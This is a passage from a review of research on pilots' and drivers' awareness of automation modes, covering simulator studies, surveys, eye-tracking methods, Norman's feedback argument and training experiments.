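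| Name both main autothrottle labels that appear during the take-off roll | 5 |
| Give the height at which go-around mode becomes available on landing | 5 |
| Name all three ways of getting out of approach mode | 3 |
| Explain how the automation holds speed in a VNAV path descent | 9 |
| Explain how it holds speed in a VNAV speed descent | 8 |

Just before the aircraft started to roll, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort the take-off. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, select reverse thrust and brake. None mentioned the autothrottle, which would push the levers forward again. When the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three of the 16 realised that they had left out a step. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Four pilots did say they would disconnect the autothrottle, but one of them thought of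 this only as standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

On a real runway, the engines could start to spool up while the pilot was trying to stop. This would not necessarily end badly, because a pilot with a hand on the levers would probably feel them move, and at 40 knots there is usually plenty of runway left. The pilots were also describing what they would do rather than doing it, and some might have done better with the levers in their hands.

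The result matters mainly because it shows how such a gap in knowledge can last for years. The aircraft passes through 40 knots in this condition on every take-off with the autothrottle engaged, but only a pilot who aborts there needs to know about it, and by then there is no time to learn it. The experienced pilots had presumably made hundreds of normal take-offs in the 737-300, none of which would have corrected a wrong idea of how the autothrottle works. An airline that judged its pilots by their routine flying would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

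The results for approach mode were similar. Once the aircraft is following the radio beams to the runway, a pilot can leave this mode by pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles, by switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, or by retuning a navigation radio. Seven pilots knew none of these methods. Another seven knew at least one but also suggested something that would not work. Six pilots thought pressing the approach button a second time would do it, and five expected to be able to select another vertical mode, such as altitude hold. These guesses were reasonable, since they would be right on many devices. But if a controller ordered an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft, a pilot would have no time to try one guess after another.

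The pilots made mistakes flying the simulator as well as answering questions. Eight of the 20 engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Five of those eight were experienced on the aircraft. Some pilots also entered a new target and then forgot to engage the mode that would use it, usually LNAV or VNAV. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that the layout may have contributed, because pilots type these targets into the control display unit but engage the modes on a separate panel.

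Experience helped with some tasks more than others, apparently because pilots learn what comes up in regular airline flying. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots, but none of the six trainees, could say that too steep a climb in vertical-speed mode leads to the reversion to level change. All 14 also knew how to program an intermediate descent, which five of the trainees could not do. But the researchers found large differences between the two groups on only three tasks, and the aborted take-off was not one of them.

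Sarter and Woods also looked at which modes pilots chose when several would work. They conclude that trainees tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation, while experienced pilots adapted. Their figures support only the claim about experienced pilots, most of whom used simpler modes near the ground and VNAV for a descent from 29,000 feet, when they had time to program it. The trainees preferred LNAV for joining a course soon after take-off, but all six chose the simpler level-change mode for a low climb, and five chose it for the descent from 29,000 feet. With only six trainees, it is hard to conclude more than that they had not yet settled on their experienced colleagues' habits.

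Pilots did worse in the simulator than expected from the earlier surveys. Sarter and Woods take this as some indication that pilots overestimate how well they understand the automation. One participant told them afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The comparison is loose because different pilots answered the surveys and the researchers had chosen difficult tests. Overconfidence is still plausible, because pilots can get through almost any flight with a few familiar methods and can fall back on the simpler modes on the panel when the FMS becomes too much trouble, so they may never have to use the parts they misunderstand.

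For the same reason, the simulator figures do not measure how likely trouble is on an ordinary flight. Woods and Sarter later described the evidence as a funnel, with many breakdowns in simulator studies, occasional and mostly harmless ones on routine airline flights, and a few that contribute to a near miss or an accident.

### A decade later

Two large surveys in the late 1990s suggest that surprises did not fade as airlines and crews got used to the technology. Novelty might have explained the early results, since the 757 was the first automated aircraft for most of Wiener's pilots.

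The first, the Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998), covered airlines in the Asia-Pacific region. Investigators distributed 5,023 questionnaires and received 1,268 replies, about a quarter. They took ten of their statements from Wiener, and the answers did not differ significantly from those he had received. Of the respondents, 61 per cent agreed that some things about the automation still took them by surprise, and 15 per cent agreed that there were modes they did not understand.

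The investigators also asked about errors, and 73 per cent of pilots admitted to having selected the wrong mode by accident at some time. That figure would include pilots who did so only once in their career, and it doesn't separate those who corrected the mistake at once from those who didn't notice it. About 31 per cent thought that modes could change without adequate indication. One pilot complained that the label for a VNAV path descent looks too much like the one for a speed descent.

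Only 10 per cent of these pilots thought automation had gone too far, and only 9 per cent thought there were too many modes. Pilots who find the automation useful on every flight may well accept an occasional surprise.

Of the 338 pilots who described a particular occasion when they had trouble with modes, 44 per cent placed it in the descent. They most often named modes that set high engine power, chiefly for a go-around, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. One pilot said that crews never practised an ordinary go-around with both engines working, even in the simulator, and that it all happened too fast to follow the changes on the FMA. This fits the poor result for go-around mode in the 1994 study. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation points to the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. Its crew had engaged the autopilot while go-around mode was still active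 and continued the approach.

In the second survey, *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (1999), Hutchins, Holder and Hayward asked Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a different airline how much they agreed with 15 of Wiener's statements. They sent out 2,909 questionnaires in 1998 and received 562 usable responses. These pilots had more than twice as much experience in automated aircraft as Wiener's, but their attitudes were very similar, though slightly more positive. Their average agreement that the aircraft still surprised them was 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

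Within this group, pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and fewer modes they did not understand. Total flying hours, most of them in older aircraft, did not have this effect. The survey cannot show whether pilots learned how the automation works or learned to avoid the parts that surprise them. A pilot who keeps to a few familiar methods will have few surprises to report, even without understanding the rest.

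Hutchins and colleagues also found that some pilots agreed that automation helped them stay ahead of the aircraft, yet also agreed that it surprised them and that they did not understand all its modes. In interviews for another project, pilots had called the automation "magic". The researchers think the pilots who gave these mixed answers likewise trust the automation to do its job without knowing how it does it.

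Pilots' answers to one statement, which the researchers added themselves, show the weakness of self-report. The statement was about always consulting the FMA to find out which mode is active. Pilots mostly agreed with it, and several who did not wrote in the margin that they knew they should consult it. The researchers suspected that others had reported what the rules require rather than what they do, but could not tell how many.

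### The Airbus A320

Sarter and Woods's first studies all concerned the Boeing 737-300. They next studied the Airbus A320, whose automation has more power to act on its own. In a survey published in 1997, they collected A320 pilots' accounts of surprises, much as they had with 737-300 pilots. They then ran a full-mission simulation, in which pilots fly a complete trip under conditions as realistic as possible, with other work competing for their attention.

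*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports that mode errors and surprises had not gone away, but the way they happened seemed to have changed. The A320 gave pilots more opportunities to step in too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. On the older aircraft, many of the problems had begun with something the pilot was trying to do, such as entering a restriction or getting out of a mode, so the pilot had a reason to be looking at the automation. A pilot may have no such reason when the automation does something nobody asked for.

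Sarter and Woods suggest that the A320's greater autonomy and the tighter coupling between its parts may be responsible. Tighter coupling means that an input to one part also affects another. In the Bangalore crash, for example, selecting a new altitude probably also set the engines to idle. This explanation is only a possibility, because the A320 differs from a 737-300 in many other ways, including its flight controls and displays.

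The Asia-Pacific survey offers a rough comparison between manufacturers. The figures below are the percentages of pilots who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Airbus captains | Boeing captains | Airbus first officers | Boeing first officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some things about the automation still surprise me | 68 | 55 | 73 | 65 |
| I worry that it may be doing something I don't know about | 33 | 16 | 35 | 20 |
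| I have selected the wrong mode by accident | 76 | 72 | 83 | 74 |
| There are some modes I still don't understand | 22 | 11 | 18 | 15 |

The widest gap is in worry about unseen activity, as one would expect if Airbus automation did more by itself. Airbus pilots were also more likely to say they looked at the FMA to find out what the aircraft was doing, so a failure to look apparently doesn't explain why they were more surprised.

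Still, the comparison should not carry much weight. The Airbus pilots averaged about 1,800 hours on their aircraft, against nearly 2,400 for the Boeing pilots, and the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation notes that this may account for some of the difference in surprise. There were also far fewer Airbus pilots, 191 against 1,047. The manufacturer is also a poor measure of how autonomous an aircraft is. A quarter of the Airbus pilots flew the A310 or A300, which predate the A320's design, while a few of the Boeing pilots flew the much newer 777.

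### Drivers of partly automated cars

Many cars now combine adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down for traffic ahead, with lane centring, which steers. The driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. In many models, lane centring can switch off while cruise control stays on, for example where the lane markings have worn away. The car continues at the same speed and, on a straight road, in nearly the same direction, so its movement gives the driver little sign that, for a moment, nobody is steering.

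In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, tested whether people could recognise such a change from the dashboard. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class, and half first received a short introduction to the symbols on the display. Most people without the introduction had trouble telling when lane centring was inactive. Many who had received it could tell, but often could not explain why the system had stopped steering. In both groups, most people struggled to understand what was happening when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead. The task was easier than it would be in real driving because nothing else demanded the volunteers' attention, but harder because they could not feel the steering wheel.

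Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher known for work on situation awareness, kept a record of six months of driving a Tesla Model S and published it in 2017. Endsley described mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, and a tendency to become distracted. The cockpit studies found similar problems, and Endsley ran into them despite having spent a career on the subject. But this is one driver's experience in one car, and the manufacturer has updated the software many times since.

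Drivers have much less preparation than pilots. The airline crews Sarter and Woods observed had classroom instruction and a series of simulator sessions, and then had to pass a four-hour simulator check. They still had gaps in their knowledge of the automation. A driver can buy or rent a partly automated car and use it the same day without any instruction. The driver also has no trained colleague in the next seat to check which mode the automation is in.

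Drivers may also have only a second or two to react. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it is travelling at 110 kilometres per hour and points one degree away from the lane's direction, it drifts sideways by about half a metre every second and starts to leave the lane in less than two seconds. The simulator pilots who were slow to notice the lost glideslope had minutes to react, because the aircraft was still roughly on course.

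Drivers who change cars or rent one may bring expectations from their old car that are wrong for the new one, because manufacturers choose their own symbols, sounds and rules for when the steering system returns control to the driver. Airline pilots, by contrast, normally qualify on a particular type of aircraft and fly it for years.

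## How is an operator's awareness of the automation measured?

Questionnaires leave out whatever pilots failed to notice, so researchers also infer awareness from what pilots do in a simulator, how they answer questions during a flight and where they look. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a chain of steps in which a pilot looks at an indication, becomes aware of it, understands it, projects what will happen next and acts. A pilot can fail at any step, and most methods cover only some of the steps.

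### Events planted in a simulated flight

The most direct method is to introduce an event that calls for a particular response and see whether the pilot makes it. Mumaw and Billman suggest that this may be the gold standard, because a pilot who makes the right correction has probably noticed the problem and understood it. When several responses would work, researchers can score the result instead, such as whether the aircraft crossed a waypoint at the required altitude and speed.

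In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (2007) recreated the mode confusion that investigators suspected at Strasbourg. Airline pilots flew simulated approaches by selecting a descent angle. On one approach, an experimenter triggered vertical-speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended steeply below the intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft was significantly off the path. The result does not show whether they missed the mode label, misread it, or saw it and failed to connect it with the descent.

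A pilot who takes the right action can also seem more aware than they are. One pilot in the 1994 simulator study, for example, would have disconnected the autothrottle only because that was standard procedure.

People in a simulator also tend to expect something to go wrong, which makes their normal awareness harder to measure. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA (Sarter, 2024), describes an experiment in which researchers paused a flight and told 12 Airbus A320 pilots that a malfunction would follow. Before the pause, the pilots had looked mostly at the flight and navigation displays. Afterwards they concentrated on the display that reports system faults. Their behavior after the warning is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they would have noticed a fault without one.

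In another experiment in the review, researchers made the airspeed readings on the captain's and first officer's displays drift slowly apart without warning, and recorded how long six crews took to notice. Pilots who spent more time checking each other's display tended to notice sooner.

### Questions during the flight

Researchers can also ask pilots what they know. In the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), developed by Mica Endsley, they freeze the simulation at unpredictable moments and blank the displays. The pilot then answers questions such as what the current altitude is, which mode is active or where the aircraft will be in a minute. The researchers check the answers against the simulator's record and calculate the share that were correct.

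The situation present assessment method (SPAM) questions pilots while the simulation is running and the displays are visible. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, and the pilot accepts it when free to answer. The delay before accepting indicates workload. The time from hearing the question to answering it correctly measures awareness, since a pilot who knows the answer, or where to find it, should respond quickly.

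SAGAT scores depend on memory, so a pilot who never memorises the active mode because it is always on the display may score badly and still be in full control. That pilot can score well on SPAM, which makes SPAM better suited to measuring observability, but its questions may prompt pilots to look at the display when they otherwise would not. With either method, pilots may learn what the researchers are interested in and monitor it more closely than usual. Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend building the questions into the scenario, for example by having pilots tell each other what they expect the automation to do.

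In a 2001 study described by Sarter, Diez and colleagues used pauses of this kind with five Boeing 777 pilots flying a desktop simulator of a 747-400, and asked them to recall as much as they could. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed, engine power and position quite accurately. They were much worse at remembering the autothrottle and pitch modes, and worst at the different modes within VNAV. They could often say that a mode was engaged but not which one. With only five pilots, all flying an unfamiliar aircraft, the study cannot reliably measure the size of these differences.

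### Why prediction is the better question

A pilot can name the current mode just by reading a label. On the 747-400, for example, VNAV can be in a path mode, labelled VNAV PTH, or an altitude mode, labelled VNAV ALT. If VNAV ALT is active in cruise, the aircraft stays level at the planned start of descent unless the pilot takes an extra step. A pilot who expects it to descend without that step can still answer "VNAV ALT" correctly when asked for the mode. Only asking what the aircraft will do at that point would reveal the misunderstanding.

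Observability also includes being able to predict what the automation will do. A display that shows the active mode, its target and any armed modes separately may leave the pilot to combine them to make that prediction. Researchers can score predictions, such as those Sarter and Woods asked for in 1994, by letting the simulation run and checking what happens.

A question about the display should be set in a situation where the answer depends on something displayed at the time, such as how close the airspeed is to the limit at which the automation switches from vertical-speed mode to level change. Almost any airline pilot can predict that an aircraft climbing to a selected altitude will level off there, even with the mode labels covered, so asking about that tests knowledge of a routine.

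Asking for a prediction may also make the pilot think ahead, so a pilot who answers correctly might not have seen what was coming without being asked. Planted events avoid this problem, and the two methods work well together.

### Ratings and incident reports

Pilots, or sometimes observers, rate how well the pilot understood the situation. Rating scales are quick to use and barely interrupt the flight, but self-ratings, like questionnaires, record only what pilots believe they know. Ratings are more informative when compared with a test of the same knowledge. A pilot who gives a high rating and then wrongly predicts what the automation will do is overconfident, which neither measure would reveal alone.

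Incident and accident reports come from real flights, with the fatigue, weather and radio traffic that a simulator reproduces only in part. Researchers can use them to find problems worth testing, but they are a poor basis for estimating rates because few people report uneventful flights. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) describes an industry analysis of 18 events in which crews lost track of the aircraft's energy or attitude. In all 18, the crew had been distracted from the flight path. Measuring how dangerous such distractions are would also require a count of the flights on which crews were just as distracted and landed normally.

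Hindsight also affects these reports. The International Civil Aviation Organization reviewed 24 accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground, and concluded that in half of them the crew had not monitored properly. But investigators know which indication turned out to matter, while the crew had to choose among many without knowing that an accident was coming.

### Where pilots look

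Eye tracking gives a continuous record without asking the pilot anything. Cameras mounted in the simulator, or in glasses that the pilot wears, estimate the direction of gaze many times a second. When the gaze holds steady, the pilot is making a fixation and can take in visual detail. Between fixations the eyes jump, and the brain suppresses vision during the jump. Researchers divide the cockpit into areas of interest, such as the airspeed scale or the flight mode annunciator (FMA), and add up the time spent on each:

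percentage dwell time = time looking at one area ÷ time looking at all areas × 100

This percentage is an average and can mislead. Sarter reports that pilots in one A340 study spent 4.7 per cent of their looking time on the FMA, while in a NASA study at least one of the two pilots was looking at it for about 12 per cent of the flight. The NASA figure covers two people and only approaches, so the higher figure does not mean that those pilots were more careful.

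Looking at an instrument more is also not necessarily better. Mumaw and colleagues compare two simulator studies of landing approaches. In one, the four best of 20 pilots looked at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the nose and wings are up or down, significantly more than the others did. In the other, pilots who looked at it more were more likely to continue an approach they should have abandoned. Pilots in the first study flew by hand and those in the second used the automation, which may explain the difference.

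A more useful measure of mode awareness is whether a pilot looked soon after a mode changed. Björklund and colleagues measured this in 2006 on 12 simulated flights from Amsterdam to London with Boeing 737 displays. According to Sarter's figures, pilots caused 247 of the 418 mode changes and the automation caused the other 171. Pilots looked at the new label within ten seconds in 47 per cent of cases, took between ten and 20 seconds in another 13 per cent, and never looked in the remaining 40 per cent. That last figure is at the upper end of the 30 to 40 per cent that the Flight Safety Foundation attributes to Boeing research.

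Björklund and colleagues found no significant difference between how often pilots checked the mode after changing it themselves and after the automation changed it, although one would expect more checks after their own changes, since they know when to look. Perhaps pilots who have just pressed a button assume that it worked. A spoken callout may not show awareness either, because a pilot can announce the mode they selected without checking which one engaged.

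The 40 per cent seems to describe individual pilots rather than crews. After a change, the pilot flying looked 56 per cent of the time and the pilot monitoring 65 per cent, so they missed 44 and 35 per cent of changes, an average of about 40. If the two pilots' misses were independent, both would have missed the same change about 15 per cent of the time (0.44 × 0.35). If they were busy at the same moments, as crews often are, the figure could be as high as 35 per cent. For safety, the number of changes that neither pilot sees probably matters more than the number each one misses.

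### The SEEV model

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studies attention, and colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict where people look when they have many displays to monitor. Its name comes from four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. A common form of the model is

P(A) = s·S − ef·Ef + ex·Ex + v·V

P(A) is the likelihood that a person will attend to area A. S is how strongly the area stands out, Ef is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it, Ex is how often the person expects to find something new there, and V is how much the information matters to the task. The small letters are weights that set how much each factor counts. Effort has a minus sign because people look less at areas that are harder to reach. A later version of the model also predicts whether and how quickly a person will notice a particular event.

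Mode labels score low on expectancy. Mumaw and colleagues explain that the model measures expectancy by how fast an indication changes. The 418 changes in the Björklund study come to about 35 per one-hour flight, or one every 103 seconds, whereas airspeed and altitude can change continuously. A pilot who glances at the labels will usually find them unchanged, and learns to expect that.

The labels also don't stand out. When one changes, a short abbreviation replaces another, and a box appears around the new one. The box soon disappears, after which nothing marks the label as new.

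Effort should be less of a problem, because the labels are at the top of the main flight display, directly in front of the pilot and close to the airspeed and altitude. But pilots select modes on a separate panel, and *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation on Boeing's research, lists that separation as a possible cause of poor monitoring. A pilot who is typing a route or looking for traffic also has to look further to see the labels.

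The labels show what the automation is set to do, so their value should make up for all this, but how much a pilot values them depends on what the pilot knows. A change between VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH means little to a pilot who does not know how they differ. On most flights, the altitude and airspeed also give pilots enough information to get by.

Mumaw and colleagues accept that the model predicts eye movements fairly accurately, but object that it explains little about where value comes from. They consider value the most important influence on an airline pilot's monitoring and the only one of the four that training can change. The model also predicts only where pilots look. When P(A) is high, a pilot is likely to look but may not take anything in.

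### The Boeing 747-400 study

Researchers from NASA, Boeing and the University of Illinois combined several of these methods in one simulator experiment. They tracked the pilots' eye movements, planted events in the flight and tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation afterwards. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400, each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter as the other pilot. Mumaw described the design in 2000, and Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the results in 2007.

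On average, the pilots spent only 2.5 per cent of the time looking at the mode labels. Their mean glance at the labels lasted 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for other parts of the same display. That amounts to about 90 seconds per hour, or some 225 glances. If the glances were evenly spaced, they would be 16 seconds apart, and pilots would catch nearly every change promptly. Pilots in eye-tracking studies miss more changes than that, which suggests that their glances come in clusters or fall on the wrong label, such as the thrust label when the pitch label has changed.

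In one planted event, a controller gave the pilots a new cruise altitude. When they entered it in the flight management system (FMS), the automation changed to VNAV ALT, and the pilots had to restore VNAV PTH for the aircraft to descend on schedule. Mumaw and Billman report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure VNAV PTH was restored before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the VNAV ALT label and done nothing. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

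The researchers also displayed false labels three times, once in the climb and twice in the descent. Each showed a pitch or autothrottle mode that did not belong in that phase of flight, but the aircraft kept flying as before. Sarter reports that 10 to 12 pilots looked at the labels each time. Only one pilot noticed a false label, early in the descent.

These figures make it possible to estimate where the chain broke.

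| | VNAV ALT in cruise | Three false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to catch the problem | 20 | 60 |
| Looked at the label | 13, if all four who acted had looked | 30 to 36 |
| Acted or noticed | 4 | 1 |
| Success among those who looked | 31 per cent | About 3 per cent |

In the VNAV ALT case, seven of the 20 pilots apparently never looked at the label. If all seven had looked, and had succeeded as often as the others who looked, about two more pilots would have restored the right mode, for a total of six. Getting pilots to look more often would have helped only a little, because most pilots who looked still didn't restore the right mode.

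To catch a false label, a pilot has to look at it, recognise that it is false, and say so. Pilots looked between 50 and 60 per cent of the time. About 3 per cent of those looks led to a pilot reporting the false label, but the data do not show how often pilots recognised one and said nothing. The recognition rate per look would be 3 per cent if every pilot who recognised a false label spoke up, and 6 per cent if only half did. The VNAV ALT result is easier to interpret, because a pilot who understood that the aircraft would not descend had a good reason to act.

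Lost eye data could change these estimates. Trackers can lose the gaze when a pilot turns away or the equipment slips, and in another experiment that Sarter reviews, researchers had eye data for only 12 of 16 pilots. If the tracker missed some looks in the 747-400 study, more pilots looked than the table shows and the success rate among them was even lower. Leaving out opportunities with no usable recording would also raise the share of pilots who looked. Neither correction would change the number who restored VNAV PTH in time, since the researchers could see that from the flight.

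### Is a false label a fair test?

Experimenters have good reason to use false labels. Crews usually discover a mode problem from the aircraft's behaviour, so testing what they learn from the label alone requires keeping that behaviour normal. This matters because a label gives little warning if pilots notice it only after the aircraft starts behaving oddly.

But a false label is an odd thing to ask pilots to catch, because they have little experience of labels that contradict everything else on the display. When the airspeed, altitude and flight path are all correct, it is sensible to give one abbreviation little weight. Some pilots may have noticed the label and blamed a fault in the simulator. With an experimenter in the other seat, they also lacked the usual colleague to mention it to. Their silence caused no problems, so the researchers had no later actions to show them who had noticed.

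The result is best taken as a measure of how little the label conveys by itself, not as evidence that pilots miss 97 per cent of the genuine mode errors they look at. The VNAV ALT event is a fairer test because the label was true and the consequences were real. The success rate among pilots who looked was about ten times as high there, but still poor. In the Johnson and Pritchett experiment, most pilots were late even though the wrong mode changed the flight path immediately. Pilots may have missed the false labels partly because the labels were artificial, but that hardly explains the failures in the other two tests.

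### Looking without understanding

Eye tracking cannot show why nine pilots looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing. They may have been thinking about something else. Pilots' thoughts wander during long periods of monitoring, and a pilot listening to a complicated clearance may look at a display without taking it in. People can also overlook something in plain view when they are concentrating on something else. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, viewers following one part of the action in a video often failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Mumaw and Billman suggest that something similar happened before the Spanair crash at Madrid in 2008, when the crew checked the flaps for take-off and did not see that the setting was wrong.

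Pilots can also notice movement at the edge of their vision, such as a rapidly changing airspeed scale, even when an eye tracker would record that they had not looked at it. Peripheral vision is less likely to help with mode labels, which a person has to look at fairly directly to read.

Researchers have looked for signs in eye-tracking data that a person is taking in what they look at. In the study by Diez and colleagues, pilots tended to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at indications they later recalled correctly. Other researchers study tiny involuntary eye movements during a fixation, but this requires equipment that samples about 1,200 times a second, and Sarter thinks the method needs further validation. A long look may also reflect confusion. In the NASA study, the rare looks at the FMA that lasted more than eight seconds came from pilots who seemed unsure what the label meant.

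The nine pilots may instead have read the label correctly but not known what it implied. The knowledge test after the flight, which asked how each VNAV mode behaves, was meant to help distinguish these explanations. A wrong answer makes ignorance the more likely explanation, but a right answer is less conclusive because pilots who can state a rule on the ground do not always apply it in the air.

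### Separating the display from the pilot's knowledge

Even a perfect record of what each pilot saw and understood would not show how much the display contributed to the failure, because understanding also depends on what the pilot already knows. "VNAV ALT" is enough for a pilot who knows it means the aircraft will stay level, but nearly anyone would have understood a message that the aircraft will not descend. The nine pilots' failure can therefore be attributed to a gap in their knowledge or to a weakness of the display, since better knowledge or a clearer message could have prevented it. The researchers concluded that low observability and gaps in understanding had both contributed.

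To separate the effect of the display from the effect of training, researchers would have to give similarly trained pilots the same event with different displays, or give differently trained pilots the same display, and compare the results. The 747-400 study tested one group of experienced pilots on one display, so it could show that the combination failed but not how many of the 16 pilots would have restored the right mode with a clearer label.

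## Does the fault lie in the feedback, the training or the operator's attention?

Nine of the 747-400 pilots looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing. A weak display, a gap in knowledge or inattention could each explain this, and researchers have used each to explain automation surprises in general. If the display is at fault, the remedy is a new display. If knowledge is, it is better training, and if attention is, it is a different division of work between the pilot and the automation.

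### Norman's argument about feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that poor feedback causes accidents that people blame on "overautomation". In his view, automation had reached an awkward middle level of intelligence. It could take over much of the work, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep its supervisors informed as a human colleague would. He thought either less or more intelligence would be an improvement.

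Norman bases the argument on three cases. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. In a 1987 incident, a three-engined jet was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept the wings level by gradually turning the control wheel. The captain did not notice that the wheel was turned to the right until the second officer remarked that tank 3 was emptying although all the engines were drawing from tank 2.

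The remaining case involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, killing the captain. The captain had become incapacitated during the approach, perhaps from a heart attack, and the first officer had not realised. The first officer had made all but one of the required callouts and received no reply, but this captain rarely replied. The captain was president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. Norman takes the case to show that the problem is missing communication, since a person can leave a colleague as uninformed as an autopilot can.

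The Cape Cod crash shows that this kind of failure can happen without automation, but it is weaker evidence that better feedback would have prevented the crash. The first officer had told the captain that the approach was too low, and the NTSB thought the steep glidepath, high descent rate and high airspeed should have caused concern. The crew had the information, but the first officer was in a poor position to take the controls from the boss. Norman also cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and first officers were very reluctant to take over.

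The case also undermines one of Norman's own thought experiments. He asks the reader to imagine that the captain of the 747 or the leaking jet had handed control to a first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more. Woods and Sarter make the same comparison. But the Cape Cod captain was human too, and had a habit of not answering even when well. The thought experiment therefore shows the value of colleagues who communicate, whether or not they are human.

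The fuel leak is the most persuasive of the three cases, because a single remark was enough to make the crew look for the problem. When Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the turned wheel despite having read the report of the original incident, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the miss. Norman attributes it to a cue that was not very noticeable and to normal cockpit work that drew attention elsewhere, so his own explanation is partly about attention.

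The China Airlines dive can also be explained in both ways. The NTSB attributed it to the captain's failure to monitor the flight instruments while preoccupied with the engine, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Norman and the NTSB agree on what the aircraft did, but no one can tell from the accident whether a message from the autopilot would have been enough to keep this crew out of trouble.

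Norman's remedy is continual feedback that informs without intruding. He does not want more alarms, which go off at a single threshold and were already too numerous. He admits that nobody yet knew how to provide unobtrusive feedback, and that attempts tended to produce a nagging "back-seat driver". Any competent programmer could add a warning for a control wheel that keeps turning, but the next problem would involve a different system. Norman argues that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. A designer asked only for a working autopilot can consider the job finished.

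### Knowledge and expectations

Researchers on a NASA project have put more weight on what pilots know. Mumaw and colleagues describe monitoring as "sensemaking", in which pilots build a picture of what the aircraft is doing and about to do, and use it to decide where to look and what to expect there. An unexpected reading surprises them and makes them revise the picture. Pilots who misunderstand a mode will expect the wrong thing, or may not know which reading matters. A better scanning pattern would not help such pilots much, and Mumaw and colleagues found that nobody had identified a meaningful one for the whole flight deck.

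Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested this knowledge by giving airline pilots written descriptions of surprises and asking for as many possible causes as the pilots could think of. Each pilot received three of five scenarios, and 178 questionnaires were usable.

| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
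|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing past a newly selected lower altitude | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after take-off although the pilot had selected a turn | 48% |
| Failed to join the new approach after a change of runway | 29% |
| Missed the altitude restrictions on a programmed descent | 21% |

Inattention cannot explain these wrong answers, because the pilots had no aircraft to fly and the questionnaire told them what had happened. Poor feedback could still be a cause. The first scenario requires little special knowledge, because a pilot flying by hand can overshoot a radio beam in the same way as the autopilot. The pilots understood the last two scenarios least, and these depend on data and calculations inside the flight management system (FMS) that pilots mostly cannot see.

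Pilots' general view of the automation predicted how well they did, but their flying hours, their experience with automation and where they had learned about it did not. Pilots who considered the FMS more predictable gave better explanations, and on the programmed descent, the better explanations came from those who considered it both more predictable and more complex. Mauro and colleagues cannot tell whether the understanding or the view came first, but understanding a system probably makes it seem predictable, rather than the reverse. They recommend teaching pilots what every mode controls, which data it uses, what its targets are, and what it does when it reaches or misses them.

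In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021) tested whether a one-hour course improved in-flight monitoring by 19 Boeing 737 first officers. Each flew two simulated descents, took the course and flew two more. The captain, who was secretly working for the researchers, made scripted errors such as selecting the wrong mode or calling for flaps at too high a speed. Other challenges came from outside the cockpit, such as a wrong altimeter setting or a false glideslope. The researchers scored the response to each of 15 challenges, mostly from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal).

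The average score rose from 2.80 before the course to 3.23 after it. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. The pilots dealt successfully with 80 challenges before the course and 103 after it, out of just over 140 planned each time, but were no faster when they succeeded. About half the pilots flew one pair of descents first and the rest flew the other pair first, so the gain is not explained by the second pair being easier.

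Practice might explain the improvement. Billman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group that flew all four descents without the course. The pilots had also spent the first hour with a captain who kept making mistakes, which would have given them a reason to check that captain more carefully in the second.

Even if the course caused the improvement, it may not have done so by improving pilots' knowledge of the automation. The course taught pilots to decide what they needed to find out, look for the evidence and choose an action, and it encouraged them to tell the captain what they saw. It did not teach the rules of each mode. Most of the scoring depended on speaking up, so a pilot who had noticed an error in the first session and kept quiet could score higher in the second by speaking up, without noticing any more errors. The experiment is encouraging about training, but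 it provides little evidence about whether poor knowledge of the automation caused the original failures.

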